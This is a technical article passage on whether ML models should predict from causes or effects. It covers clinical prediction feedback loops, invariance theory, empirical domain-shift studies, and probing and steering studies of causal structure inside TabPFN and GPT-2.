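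The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. In that setting, the AUC cannot fall if the treatment harms neither group and the hospital gives it only to patients with the better prognosis. Whether the model does harm depends on the old policy. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, giving a helpful treatment to the patients with the better prognosis would save lives and also raise the AUC.

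Sepsis alerts usually work the other way round, because clinicians treat the patients with the worse prognosis. Suppose a model separates patients with a 20% risk of septic shock from patients with a 5% risk, and prompt treatment lowers the higher risk to 5%. The alerts prevent three quarters of the cases of shock in the high-risk group, but the AUC falls to 0.5. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success and warns that clinicians may lose trust in it because it appears to overestimate risk.

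Calibration gives a better clue than the AUC. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it is useless for treatment decisions. If the outcomes in each group still match the old predictions, changing the treatment did not affect them.

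Retraining can make the harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. The hospital refuses them a scarce form of life support because their predicted chance is below 10%, and they die. A model retrained on these deaths then predicts a 0% chance for similar patients, even if the technology has since improved enough to save some of them.

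One remedy is to estimate the outcome under each possible treatment, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. For the patients with pneumonia and asthma, such a model would give a risk of 20% with ordinary care and 6% with intensive care. Estimating both figures requires a randomised trial, or records that include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The 20% could not be estimated from the pneumonia records, because nobody with asthma received ordinary care. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend randomly assigning hospitals or wards to use a model or not, and comparing their patients' outcomes.

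The evidence on this point is mixed for Epic's model. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the original version did not lead to earlier antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite another in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts began. They caution that the second study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one.

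Alerts can also affect the label directly, since an alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures. They think the effect was small, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version and recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new one arrived.

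### Diagnosis instead of early warning

The case against using orders is much weaker when the purpose is diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* distinguishes predicting that a patient will develop sepsis from detecting sepsis that is already present. For detection, effects of the disease are often the best evidence available. Piccininni and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease, which changes the level of tau protein in the fluid around the brain and spine. Changing the tau level would not cure anyone, but that is no reason to exclude it from a diagnostic model.

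The result of a blood culture is useful in the same way, because it gives the clinician new information. The order alone gives the clinician no new information, but it may inform someone else, such as a doctor starting a shift, a team that looks for sepsis across the whole hospital, or a researcher counting past cases. In the example with 1,000 patients, a sepsis team that visited the 135 patients with orders would find 40 of the 50 cases. About 30% of the patients the team visited would have sepsis, compared with 5% if it chose patients at random.

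Treatment records can also help a model interpret its other inputs. Infection causes fever and paracetamol lowers it, so body temperature is a collider between the infection and the drug. A normal temperature is weaker evidence against infection in a patient who has just taken paracetamol, and a model without the medication record will underestimate that patient's risk. But the same record may also reveal what the clinician already suspects, so developers of early-warning models face a trade-off when deciding whether to include it.

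## Sixteen prediction tasks: do causes carry over to new domains better than effects?

In a test on 16 real tasks, models with every available feature were more accurate in new domains than models restricted to causes. A domain is a population or setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital. A sepsis model trained at one hospital may do worse at another, where clinicians order blood cultures for different reasons. Infection leads to sepsis in much the same way at both, so one might expect a model that predicts from causes to stay accurate where a model that predicts from effects fails. A theorem supports this expectation under certain conditions.

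### The worst-case guarantee

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a property called invariance. The target's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same whatever anyone does to the other variables, including those causes. In the four-variable lung system, Y = C + U_Y holds whether or not people take cough syrup.

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and connects it to prediction error. Among all linear models, the one with the true causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case squared error across arbitrarily strong changes to the features.

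We can check this in the lung system. Take any linear model, Ŷ = αC + βS + γT, and let an opponent set the three features to c, s and t. The disease is then c + U_Y, so the average squared error is

((α − 1)c + βs + γt)² + 1

Unless α = 1 and β = γ = 0, the opponent can make this error as large as they like. Ŷ = C is therefore the only model with a limit on its error, which is 1 whatever the opponent does. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) extends the result to non-linear mechanisms, provided the opponent can intervene on every variable except the target.

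The guarantee needs four conditions:

- The model's inputs include all the direct causes of the target.
- The target responds to its causes in the same way in every domain.
- No hidden variable affects both the target and its causes.
- The features can change by any amount.

If the last condition fails, a model that uses only the parents still has a stable error, but another model may do better in every domain that can occur.

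Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated a case that suits the theory. They trained models to predict lung cancer in an observational study and applied them to a randomised trial. The features were smoking, diet and lung volume, which was a collider. In the observational data, models with all three features were more accurate than models with only smoking and diet. They did worse in the trial, where participant selection had removed the usual correlation between lung volume and smoking.

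Peters and colleagues also use invariance to search for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, takes data from several domains and tests whether each subset of the features predicts the target in the same way in every domain. It returns only the features shared by all the subsets that pass. With tests at the 5% level, the method has at least a 95% probability of returning either only direct causes or no features at all.

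### How much does the symptom have to change?

In the lung system, the model with all three features is Ŷ = 0.5C + 0.5S − 0.5T. Suppose we move it to a domain where the disease affects the cough by a different amount:

S = aY + T + U_S

In the training domain, the slope a was 1. Substituting the new cough into the model gives an error of

Ŷ − Y = −½(1 − a)C − (1 − a/2)U_Y + ½U_S

and its variance is

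(1 − a)²/4 + (1 − a/2)² + 1/4

The model that uses only the cause has an error variance of 1 at every slope.

| Slope a in the new domain | All features, trained at a = 1 | Cause only | All features, retrained in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

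The first two models are equally good when a² − 3a + 1 = 0, which gives slopes of about 0.38 and 2.62. So using the cause alone is better only if the disease's effect on the cough falls by more than 62% or grows to more than 2.6 times its old size. A moderate increase even improves the full model, because a cough that responds more strongly to the disease carries more information about it.

The break-even points depend on the noise. If the cough tracked the disease almost perfectly in training, with Var(U_S) = 0.01, the model would rely almost entirely on the cough, and the break-even slopes would be about 0.29 and 1.72.

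The slope might also stay the same while every patient's cough gets worse by a fixed amount t, perhaps because the air is drier. The full model's average squared error is then 0.5 + t²/4, which passes 1 when t is about 1.41, or 0.7 of the cough's standard deviation in the training data.

A developer who knows the shift will be no larger than this has a better option than either model. Weighting the measurement S − T by 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the cause by 0.75, keeps the error at or below 0.75. In general, the best weight on the measurement is 1/(2 + t²), where t is now the largest possible shift. This weight reaches zero only if the shift has no limit. Anchor regression, a method for linear systems, makes this kind of compromise between the full model and the causal one.

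### What Nastl and Hardt tested

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the theory on 16 classification tasks, using real tabular data about health, work, education, social benefits and voting. Each task had data from more than one domain. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains were racial groups.

They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A larger set, "arguably causal", also included features that might affect the target, or that both affect it and are affected by it. In five tasks they also identified anti-causal features, which the target almost certainly affects.

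For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure, heart disease and strokes were anti-causal. So was health insurance, because the cost of treating diabetes encourages people to get insured.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
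|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 | none |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

For each selection they trained many kinds of model, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for new domains. They trained 42,000 models for the main results and another 468,000 to check them. They chose settings using only data from the training domains, then measured accuracy in those domains and in the new one.

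Up to error bars, models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new domain in all 16 tasks. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and they did at least as well as models using only the causal features in every task.

In seven tasks, models lost significantly less accuracy on moving to a new domain when they used all the features than when they used only the causal ones. The causal features had a clear advantage on this measure only for deaths in hospital, and that was because the causal model predicted the majority outcome for everyone.

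In all five tasks, the anti-causal features alone predicted no better than a constant in the training domain, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five.

The lung system shows that a feature can predict poorly on its own and still improve a model. When models trained at a slope of 1 are tested at a slope of 0.5, the error variance is 1.33 with only the symptom and the allergy, 1 with only the cause, and 0.88 with all three. Predictions from the cause and from the symptom have different errors, so combining the two features can help even after the symptom has become less reliable.

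Five special causal methods did no better than an ordinary model using the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt tested them on the eight tasks with enough training domains. One of the five, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation of the features from which the same classifier is best in every domain. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks. Another search method, the PC algorithm, identified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is much more plausibly an effect.

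The one exception was predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly. Removing the feature that recorded which skill the question tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new domain. The tested skill is clearly a cause of the pupil's result, so this exception isn't evidence that causes carry over better either.

### How far the result reaches

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory, but they doubt that its assumptions hold in this kind of data.

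The condition that the inputs include every direct cause surely fails, since four features cannot include all the causes of diabetes, nor five all the causes of death in hospital. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models mostly predicted the majority label, so their results are weak evidence about whether causal relationships are stable. A model that always predicts the majority label loses accuracy in a new domain exactly when that label is less common there.

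The arguably causal selections are much larger and better approximate the full set of causes. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the models using them had a loss of accuracy in the new domain indistinguishable from that of the models using all features. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using only a few features that are certainly causes than against using a nearly complete set of causes. But many arguably causal features are also partly effects of the target, such as obesity when the target is diabetes, so this comparison does not cleanly separate causes from effects.

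Some of the differences were also small. In the diabetes task, accuracy in the new domain ranged from about 82.5% to 83.5% across the plotted models, even though one always made the same prediction. In the income task, the range was about 20 percentage points. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusions with balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight, so the results do not depend merely on how common each class is.

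The shifts may have been too mild for causal features to do best. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features did best only when the shift was strong, as in the calculation above. They also observe that if the domains are reweightings of one another, the best classifier for one domain is the best for all. This is true if the domains differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, in which case a developer should use every feature. Such differences cannot fully explain the results in the two tasks where the anti-causal features did so badly alone.

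The objections do not change the advice much for someone choosing features for a table like these, because they will also have an incomplete list of causes and shifts of ordinary size. The objections matter more in settings that the study did not cover. Nastl and Hardt note that other researchers have found causal methods useful for pneumonia, where a hospital's treatment policy determines the apparent effect of asthma, and for changes in hospital record systems. They also mention promising results on two sets of images.

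### Domains that differ in the target

The theory allows the features to change between domains but not the way the target responds to its causes. Real domains often break this rule. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), a direct reply to Nastl and Hardt, gives the example of food stamps. US states have different eligibility rules, so two households with the same income and size may get different results. Nastl and Hardt themselves cite studies in which smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but much less so in California.

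When the target's own mechanism changes, its effects can be safer features than its causes. Suppose unrecorded air pollution makes the lung disease worse by m units for everyone in a new town. The cause-only model has no feature that reflects this change, so its average squared error rises from 1 to 1 + m². The full model also uses coughs, which are worse in the new town. This corrects half of the mistake, so its error rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + m²/4. With m = 2, the error is 5 for the cause-only model and 1.5 for the full model.

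In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf and colleagues distinguished causal learning, where the features are causes of the target Y, from anti-causal learning, where they are its effects. They assume that a cause's distribution and the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect contain no information about each other. In causal learning, we can then expect P(Y | features) to stay the same when the distribution of the features changes, while in anti-causal learning we can expect P(features | Y) to stay the same when the distribution of Y changes.

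Suppose 80% of people with a disease have a symptom, compared with 10% of people without it. If 5% of the population has the disease, a person with the symptom has a 30% chance of having it. In a town where 30% have the disease, the chance is 77%. The disease produces the symptom at the same rate in both populations, but a model trained in the first to predict the disease from the symptom will be badly wrong in the second.

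The developer can correct this model without any diagnoses from the new town. If a share q of its people have the symptom, the share p with the disease satisfies q = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p). If a survey finds the symptom in 31% of people, then 30% have the disease, and the probability of disease given the symptom becomes 77%.

No similar method works when the feature is a cause of the target. We can't learn how strongly smoking affects health in a new town by counting its smokers. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore predicted that unlabelled data (records of the features without the target) can help in anti-causal problems but not in causal ones, and supported this by reanalysing results from three earlier studies. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which looks back on this work, notes that many ordinary classification problems turned out to be anti-causal.

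The repair works only if the disease produces the symptom in the same way in both towns, so it would fail if the new town had more cough medicine as well as more disease.

### Hidden causes that change between domains

Reddy and colleagues attribute Nastl and Hardt's result to hidden common causes whose distribution differs between domains. A shift in these hidden causes changes the features, the target and the relationship between them, so even the target's direct causes no longer predict it in a stable way.

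In an earlier version of the lung system, hidden poverty H increased smoke exposure and also harmed the lungs directly. Suppose a welfare office has a noisy record of poverty, W = H + U_W, where the noise has variance 1. Welfare payments neither cause the disease nor result from it. We train three models in one region and use them in another where average poverty is three units higher:

| Inputs | Average squared error, training region | Average squared error, poorer region |
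|---|---|---|
| Smoke exposure | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Smoke exposure and welfare record | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Smoke exposure, cough and allergy | 0.6 | 0.96 |

The welfare record helps with prediction because it is a proxy for the hidden cause, but the cough helps more because it reflects the disease itself, regardless of what made the disease worse.

Reddy and colleagues describe this trade-off with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let E be the domain and X the features that a model uses. The relevant identity is

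I(X; Y) = I(X; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X)

The first term on the right is the information that the features give about the target within each domain. The second is how much the target differs between domains, which doesn't depend on the choice of features. The last is how much of that difference remains once we know the features. A good proxy raises the first term and lowers the last. A method that keeps only features with the same relationship to the target in every domain may discard such proxies.

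They also simulated an extreme case in which the target rises with a feature within every domain but falls with it in a regression on the pooled data. Methods designed for new domains also got the direction wrong. Giving the regression summary statistics for each domain, such as the feature's average, corrected the direction. Adding a proxy for the hidden cause brought the predictions closer to those of a model that had the hidden cause as an input.

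This explanation fits the 16 tasks well, but the evidence for it is indirect, since no one can measure the hidden variables in the real data. In conference slides on the same work, Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen — Confounding is to Blame*, report accuracy in new domains for the three selections of features:

| Method | What it does | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
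|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Adds up many decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| MLP | A standard neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | Minimises the error in the worst training domain | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | Penalises differences in error between domains | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The narrow causal selection comes last with every method, but the arguably causal selection does slightly better than all the features with three of the five. Nastl and Hardt compared the best models they could find for each selection, so their conclusion does not guarantee that a particular method will do better with every column added. XGBoost with all the features still has the best result in the table. Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, that boosting methods,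 the family that includes XGBoost, perform better under hidden shifts in real tabular data than methods designed for new domains.

### Keeping the effects that do not shift

If some effects are stable across domains and others are not, a model can keep the stable ones instead of using only causes or all features. The stable blanket of Pfister and colleagues, introduced earlier for interventions on symptoms, also applies to domains. It leaves out children whose mechanisms differ between domains, along with those children's descendants. It equals the Markov blanket if nothing shifts, and contains only the parents if every feature's mechanism can shift.

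Take the X-ray shadow from the earlier example, R = Y + U_R, and suppose that R responds to the disease in the same way everywhere while the slope of the cough changes to a. A model with all the features now averages C, S − T and R, and its error variance is

((1 − a)² + (2 − a)² + 2) / 9

The stable blanket, C and R, has an error variance of 0.5 at every slope. It beats the full model when the slope is below 0.5 or above 2.5. The cause alone beats the full model only when the slope is below −0.30 or above 3.30, so the disease would have to start suppressing coughs or more than triple its effect on them. A second, stable effect makes the case for using causes alone much weaker, because the full model gives the cough less weight and the stable blanket predicts better than the cause alone at every slope.

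To find stable features without knowing the graph, Pfister and colleagues fit a regression to each subset of the features and score it on how little it varies between the training domains and how well it predicts. They average the regressions that pass both tests. They applied this method to 315 liver samples from mice on low-fat and high-fat diets, using the levels of 3,939 proteins to predict the level of one that helps make cholesterol. Many of the proteins the method selected were already known to belong to the cholesterol pathway or a neighbouring one. The method could also separate proteins whose relationship with the target was the same on both diets from those whose relationship changed.

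A search like this can find only instabilities that occur in the training domains. If the cough's slope is the same in every hospital that supplied data, the developer cannot tell from the data whether it will differ in a new hospital.

Even the full set of stable features does not always have the lowest worst-case error. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a condition on the graph under which it does, and a counterexample in which the condition fails and a smaller set does better.

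### A few labelled examples from the new domain

Developers often have a little data from the place where they will use a model. A hospital might have thousands of labelled records from elsewhere and a few dozen of its own. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out when causal knowledge helps in this situation.

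Their main example, a simplified model of skin cancer, has two causes and two symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y
X₃ = Y + U₃
X₄ = Y + U₄

All the independent terms have variance 1. In the new domain, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each shift upwards by t, but X₄ keeps its old mechanism. The average squared errors of models trained in the old domain are:

| Inputs | Error in the new domain |
|---|---|
| One cause, X₁ | 2 + t² |
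| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.5 |
| All four features | 0.33 + t²/9 |

The full model is best up to a shift of about 1.22, and the stable blanket is best beyond that. The model with only one of the causes is worse than the full model at every shift, and its error grows nine times as fast. An incomplete list of causes is therefore risky, and invariant causal prediction can produce one. If X₁ is the only feature that differs between the training domains, the method returns X₁ alone.

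The size of the shift is usually unknown, so the developer has to use labelled examples from the new domain to choose between candidate models. Let Δ be the difference between two models' errors in that domain. Kostin and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data from the old domain, about 1/Δ labelled examples are enough to get the benefit of the better model, provided that its error is small enough and the number of examples exceeds a minimum that grows with the number of features. They also prove that no method can reliably do this with many fewer. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples can require about 1/Δ² examples, so halving Δ can quadruple the number needed instead of doubling it.

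Their procedure trains one model on the old data for each candidate set of features. It uses half of the new examples to discard any candidate whose predictions are too far from those of a model trained only on the new data. It uses the other half to average the remaining candidates, discard those far from the average, and repeat. If no candidate survives the first comparison, it returns the model trained only on the new data. The guarantee therefore includes not doing much worse than that model.

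Causal knowledge shortens the list of candidate feature subsets. Someone who knows the skin-cancer graph and which mechanisms shift needs to compare only the stable blanket with the full model, while someone who knows neither has to consider all 16 subsets of the four features.

In simulations with four or eight labelled examples, this knowledge made little difference when the shift was small, because the full model was clearly best and the procedure found it with any list. It also made little difference when the shift was very large, because the unstable models were so bad that a few examples were enough to rule them out. It mattered most for medium shifts, where four examples were too few for the procedure to reject the unstable models. Its error then rose above that of the stable blanket, and the gap was larger for longer lists. With eight examples, the problem was much smaller.

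The theorems cover linear regression and take the list of candidates as given. Producing a useful list can be the harder part. Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others, using data from cells in which researchers had disabled various genes. No set of features passed the test for invariance across the training domains, so they had to use all 512 subsets of the nine genes as candidates. They attribute this failure to the many unobserved variables in the system.

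## Inside the network: can a model that predicts from effects still represent the true graph?

A doctor who knows that lung disease causes coughing will still use a cough to diagnose lung disease. The arrow from the cough to the doctor's estimate describes how the doctor reasons, not what the doctor believes about the body. Similarly, the graph of a trained network's computation runs from the inputs through its internal values to the output, but the network could also have learned a different graph that represents how the variables affect one another in the world.

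Imagine three doctors who all predict the severity of the disease with the best formula for the four-variable system, Ŷ = 0.5C + 0.5S − 0.5T:

- One has memorised the formula from old records.
- One knows the true equations and derived the formula from them.
- One takes the formula to be the mechanism of the disease, and therefore believes that coughing makes it worse.

If the noise is normally distributed, the mistaken doctor's graph can produce exactly the same records as the true one. One reason to doubt the doctor's graph is that it requires the allergy's direct effect on the disease to cancel its effect through the cough, a coincidence that the faithfulness assumption rules out.

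The three doctors make identical predictions for ordinary patients, but not when someone tells them that conditions have changed. If an experiment replaces every cough with a random one, the doctor with the true equations will ignore the cough, while the other two will keep using the formula. If the disease instead starts to affect the cough twice as strongly, the doctor with the true equations can work out the new weights before seeing any new patients.

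### Agents that cope with every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a reward. Prediction is a special case where the decision is Ŷ and the reward increases as the error decreases.

Someone then shifts the environment by changing variables according to a fixed rule, such as setting a variable to a constant, adding an amount to it or turning every yes into a no. A shift can also be a random mixture of several such changes. The agent is told how the environment has shifted but cannot retrain. Its regret is the average reward it loses compared with the best possible policy in the shifted environment.

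If the agent has zero regret under all these shifts, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that can influence the reward. If its regret is small, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate model, which may lack some weak arrows. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can work out a policy with low regret.

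The proof looks for the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must guess whether a patient has a disease, knows nothing about the patient and gets one point for a correct guess. The disease affects 20% of people, so the agent guesses "no". Now let a shift give the disease to a random share q of the population. Everyone else keeps the original risk of 20%, so the total is:

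share with the disease = q + 0.2(1 − q)

This passes one half at q = 0.375, where a perfect agent switches to "yes". An observer who sees the switch can calculate that the original rate was 20%. If everyone is also made to smoke and the switch moves to q = 0.17, the observer can infer that smoking raises the rate to 40%. If everyone is made to cough and the switch stays at 0.375, coughing does not affect the disease.

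The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward, and that the best decision depends on the environment. The graph must include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them. The theorem also excludes finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes only how much the target varies and so never changes the best decision.

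"Learned" here means that an observer could reconstruct the graph from the agent's responses to shifts, as Richens and Everitt did for simulated agents in 1,000 random environments. The theorem does not locate the graph inside the agent or show that any internal part corresponds to an arrow.

### What ordinary training leaves out

A model trained on one hospital's records does not meet these conditions. It has no input that describes a shift, and its training does not penalise wrong responses to one. Its accuracy on similar patients does not bound its regret elsewhere.

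The records may not contain the necessary information, because data on a label Y and a feature X are often not enough to determine which causes the other. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to shifts in both variables therefore includes a hidden causal discovery problem. Unlabelled data from a new domain could help solve it. If a change known to act on Y also changes the distribution of X, then Y affects X.

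An agent that copes with only some shifts may have learned only part of the graph. Richens and Everitt expect this, but their theorems cover only agents that cope with the full set of shifts. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the approach to agents that pursue goals over many steps. It also proves that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without learning how its actions change the environment. An ordinary predictive model is scored on one answer at a time, so it needs this knowledge even less.

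### Networks trained on simulated causal systems

TabPFN, one of the networks in the comparison of 3,450 synthetic tables, is a good test case because its developers trained it on tables from simulated causal systems. Unlike FADO, which learned to output causal effects, TabPFN learned only to predict a target column. Inferring the graph could help it predict that column, but it could also succeed by learning which columns are informative.

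Swelam and colleagues (2025), in *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?*, looked for the graph with a probe, a second model trained to read some quantity from a network's internal values. They kept TabPFN's weights fixed and trained a decoder with 3.6 million parameters to estimate the probability of each possible arrow in the graph. Training took 100,000 steps, with 32 simulated tables per step. They tested the decoder on 500 tables with 5 to 20 features.

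The decoder did better than several statistical methods for causal discovery. Its AUC, here the probability that a real arrow scores higher than an absent one, was close to that of AVICI, a network built to find causal graphs. The decoder did best with layers 4 to 6 of TabPFN's 12. It did worse when the researchers gave TabPFN random weights or deliberately made it worse at prediction, so TabPFN's original training had helped.

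It is less clear how much of the graph TabPFN itself had inferred, because the decoder's design mattered about as much as the choice of network, and the decoder was trained with the correct graphs. Half the rows in each test table also came from interventions and were labeled with the variable that had been set. Such rows can reveal the direction of an arrow, but ordinary tables do not contain them.

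Without such rows, the limit described earlier for two normally distributed variables applies to every probe. If X → Y and Y → X produce the same distribution of tables, they also produce the same distribution of internal values, so no probe, however large, can tell the two systems apart.

A probe can also have a high AUC even if it can't detect the direction of arrows. Suppose a graph has eight variables and ten arrows, and a probe detects every connection but assigns its direction at random. Of the 46 ordered pairs without an arrow, 36 are unconnected and ten are real arrows reversed. On average, the probe ranks a real arrow above all the unconnected pairs and half of the reversed ones, for an AUC of 0.89.

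### Attention to parents

Other researchers have examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much the internal values for one column draw on those for another. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering*, measured attention from the target to each feature in TabPFN's second version. They used 300 linear and 300 non-linear systems with 5 to 12 variables. The table shows how well attention distinguished the target's parents from other features in the linear systems, measured by AUC:

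| Layer | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

By the last layer, a parent received an average attention of 0.28, compared with 0.08 for more distant ancestors and for features that were not ancestors.

The network may have learned to attend to causes, but it would have produced the same pattern by attending to the most useful features, whether or not they were causes. This is because the target was always the last variable in the causal order, so it had no effects and its Markov blanket consisted of its parents. Putting the target in the middle of the graph would separate the two explanations. In the lung system, a network that attends to causes would attend only to smoke exposure, while one that attends to useful features would also attend to the cough and the allergy.

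Attention between features is a better test because neither feature is the target. Single attention heads (the parallel units that make up each layer's attention) performed close to chance on this test. A probe that combined all six heads in a layer reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.68, but a probe that ignores direction could also reach that score.

*LimiX-2* (2026) trained a network to fill in missing values in any column as well as to predict a target. It reports that the network's attention recovered causal skeletons more accurately than other tabular networks and dedicated causal-discovery methods did. A skeleton records which variables share an arrow but not which way the arrow points, so it would not distinguish a doctor who thinks the disease causes coughing from one who thinks coughing causes the disease. Finding useful features is not enough to recover a skeleton, because a spouse such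 as the allergy helps predict the disease but shares no arrow with it.

TabPFN also doesn't seem to store what it learns about a table in a fixed format. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found that simple probes could read intermediate results of a calculation from the network's internal values. Probes for the coefficients of the underlying function worked within one fit but failed when the network received a different training table.

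### Reading an internal value and changing it

Even a perfect probe would not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Suppose a small network for the lung system computes three internal values and an output:

h₁ = C, h₂ = S − T, h₃ = T
Ŷ = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂

A probe can read the allergy from h₃ without error, but h₃ has no effect on the output. We have to intervene to discover this. Ablation removes an internal value, for example by setting it to its average. For a patient with C = 2, S = 6 and T = 2, ablating h₃ leaves the prediction at 3, while ablating h₂ lowers it to 1. Steering adds to an internal value, and adding one unit to h₂ raises the prediction by 0.5.

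These interventions show that h₂ is a cause of Ŷ, but they give no evidence about what causes Y. If coughing did cause the disease, as the mistaken doctor believes, the records could be the same, training could produce the same network, and every ablation would then give the same result.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out which claims each kind of evidence supports:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
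|---|---|---|
| Probe | The internal values contain the information | Whether the network uses it |
| Ablation | Removing a part changes the output on the tested inputs | Whether other parts could do the same job |
| Activation patching (copying a value from one run into another) | Changing a part is enough to shift the output | Whether the part is necessary |
| Steering | A direction in the internal values controls the output | Whether it represents a single concept |

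A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. In a typical case, a paper calls the result of activation patching "the circuit" for a behaviour, when other circuits might also produce the behaviour.

They are more pessimistic about counterfactual claims, which concern what would have happened on one particular input. Researchers can test these claims more easily in networks than in patients, because they can run the same input again with one internal value changed. It is still difficult to justify the replacement value and the choice of what to hold fixed.

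### Interventions inside TabPFN

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ablated attention heads in TabPFN 2.5. In one task the target was ab + c, where a, b and c were independent features. Removing one head in the first layer changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the effect of any other head in any layer. A second head in the same layer had equally concentrated attention, but removing it had almost no effect. Strong attention to a feature is therefore weak evidence that the prediction depends on it, which is another reason to be cautious about the attention to parents.

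In a task with 50 features, the same head again had the largest effect, but in layer 16. When Gupta and colleagues steered the network with a direction calculated from one set of cases, they found almost no improvement on other cases. They studied only two artificial tasks, and in both every feature was a cause of the target, so the results do not show how the network handles effects.

Li, Al Jorf and colleagues used steering to supply a causal graph from outside the network. They increased the target's attention to its ancestors, then tested the network after intervening on a non-ancestor. Across 144 simulated systems, AUC rose by an average of 0.011, or by 0.029 when they tuned the steering strength on the same kind of shift. Steering with a random graph gave no such gain.

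The graph evidently contained information that the network was not already using. The network may still have represented that information, because TabPFN has no input that describes an intervention. Like a doctor who hasn't been told about the cough syrup, it could have the right graph and still apply the wrong formula. The benefit also depended on the version. In a separate comparison at a fixed strength, the gain was 0.021 in version 2 and 0.003 in version 2.5, although the two versions predicted about equally well.

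### Sentiment features in a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compares attributions with interventions inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activity of one layer as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained probes on these features to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the better probe was right 76% of the time. SHAP and two related methods scored how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction.

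To measure the features' effects on the language model itself, the researchers steered 116 of them one at a time and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For a probe with a small neural network, the three attribution methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The size of a feature's SHAP score correlated at only 0.28 with the size of its measured effect, and SHAP did not predict the direction of the effect at all.

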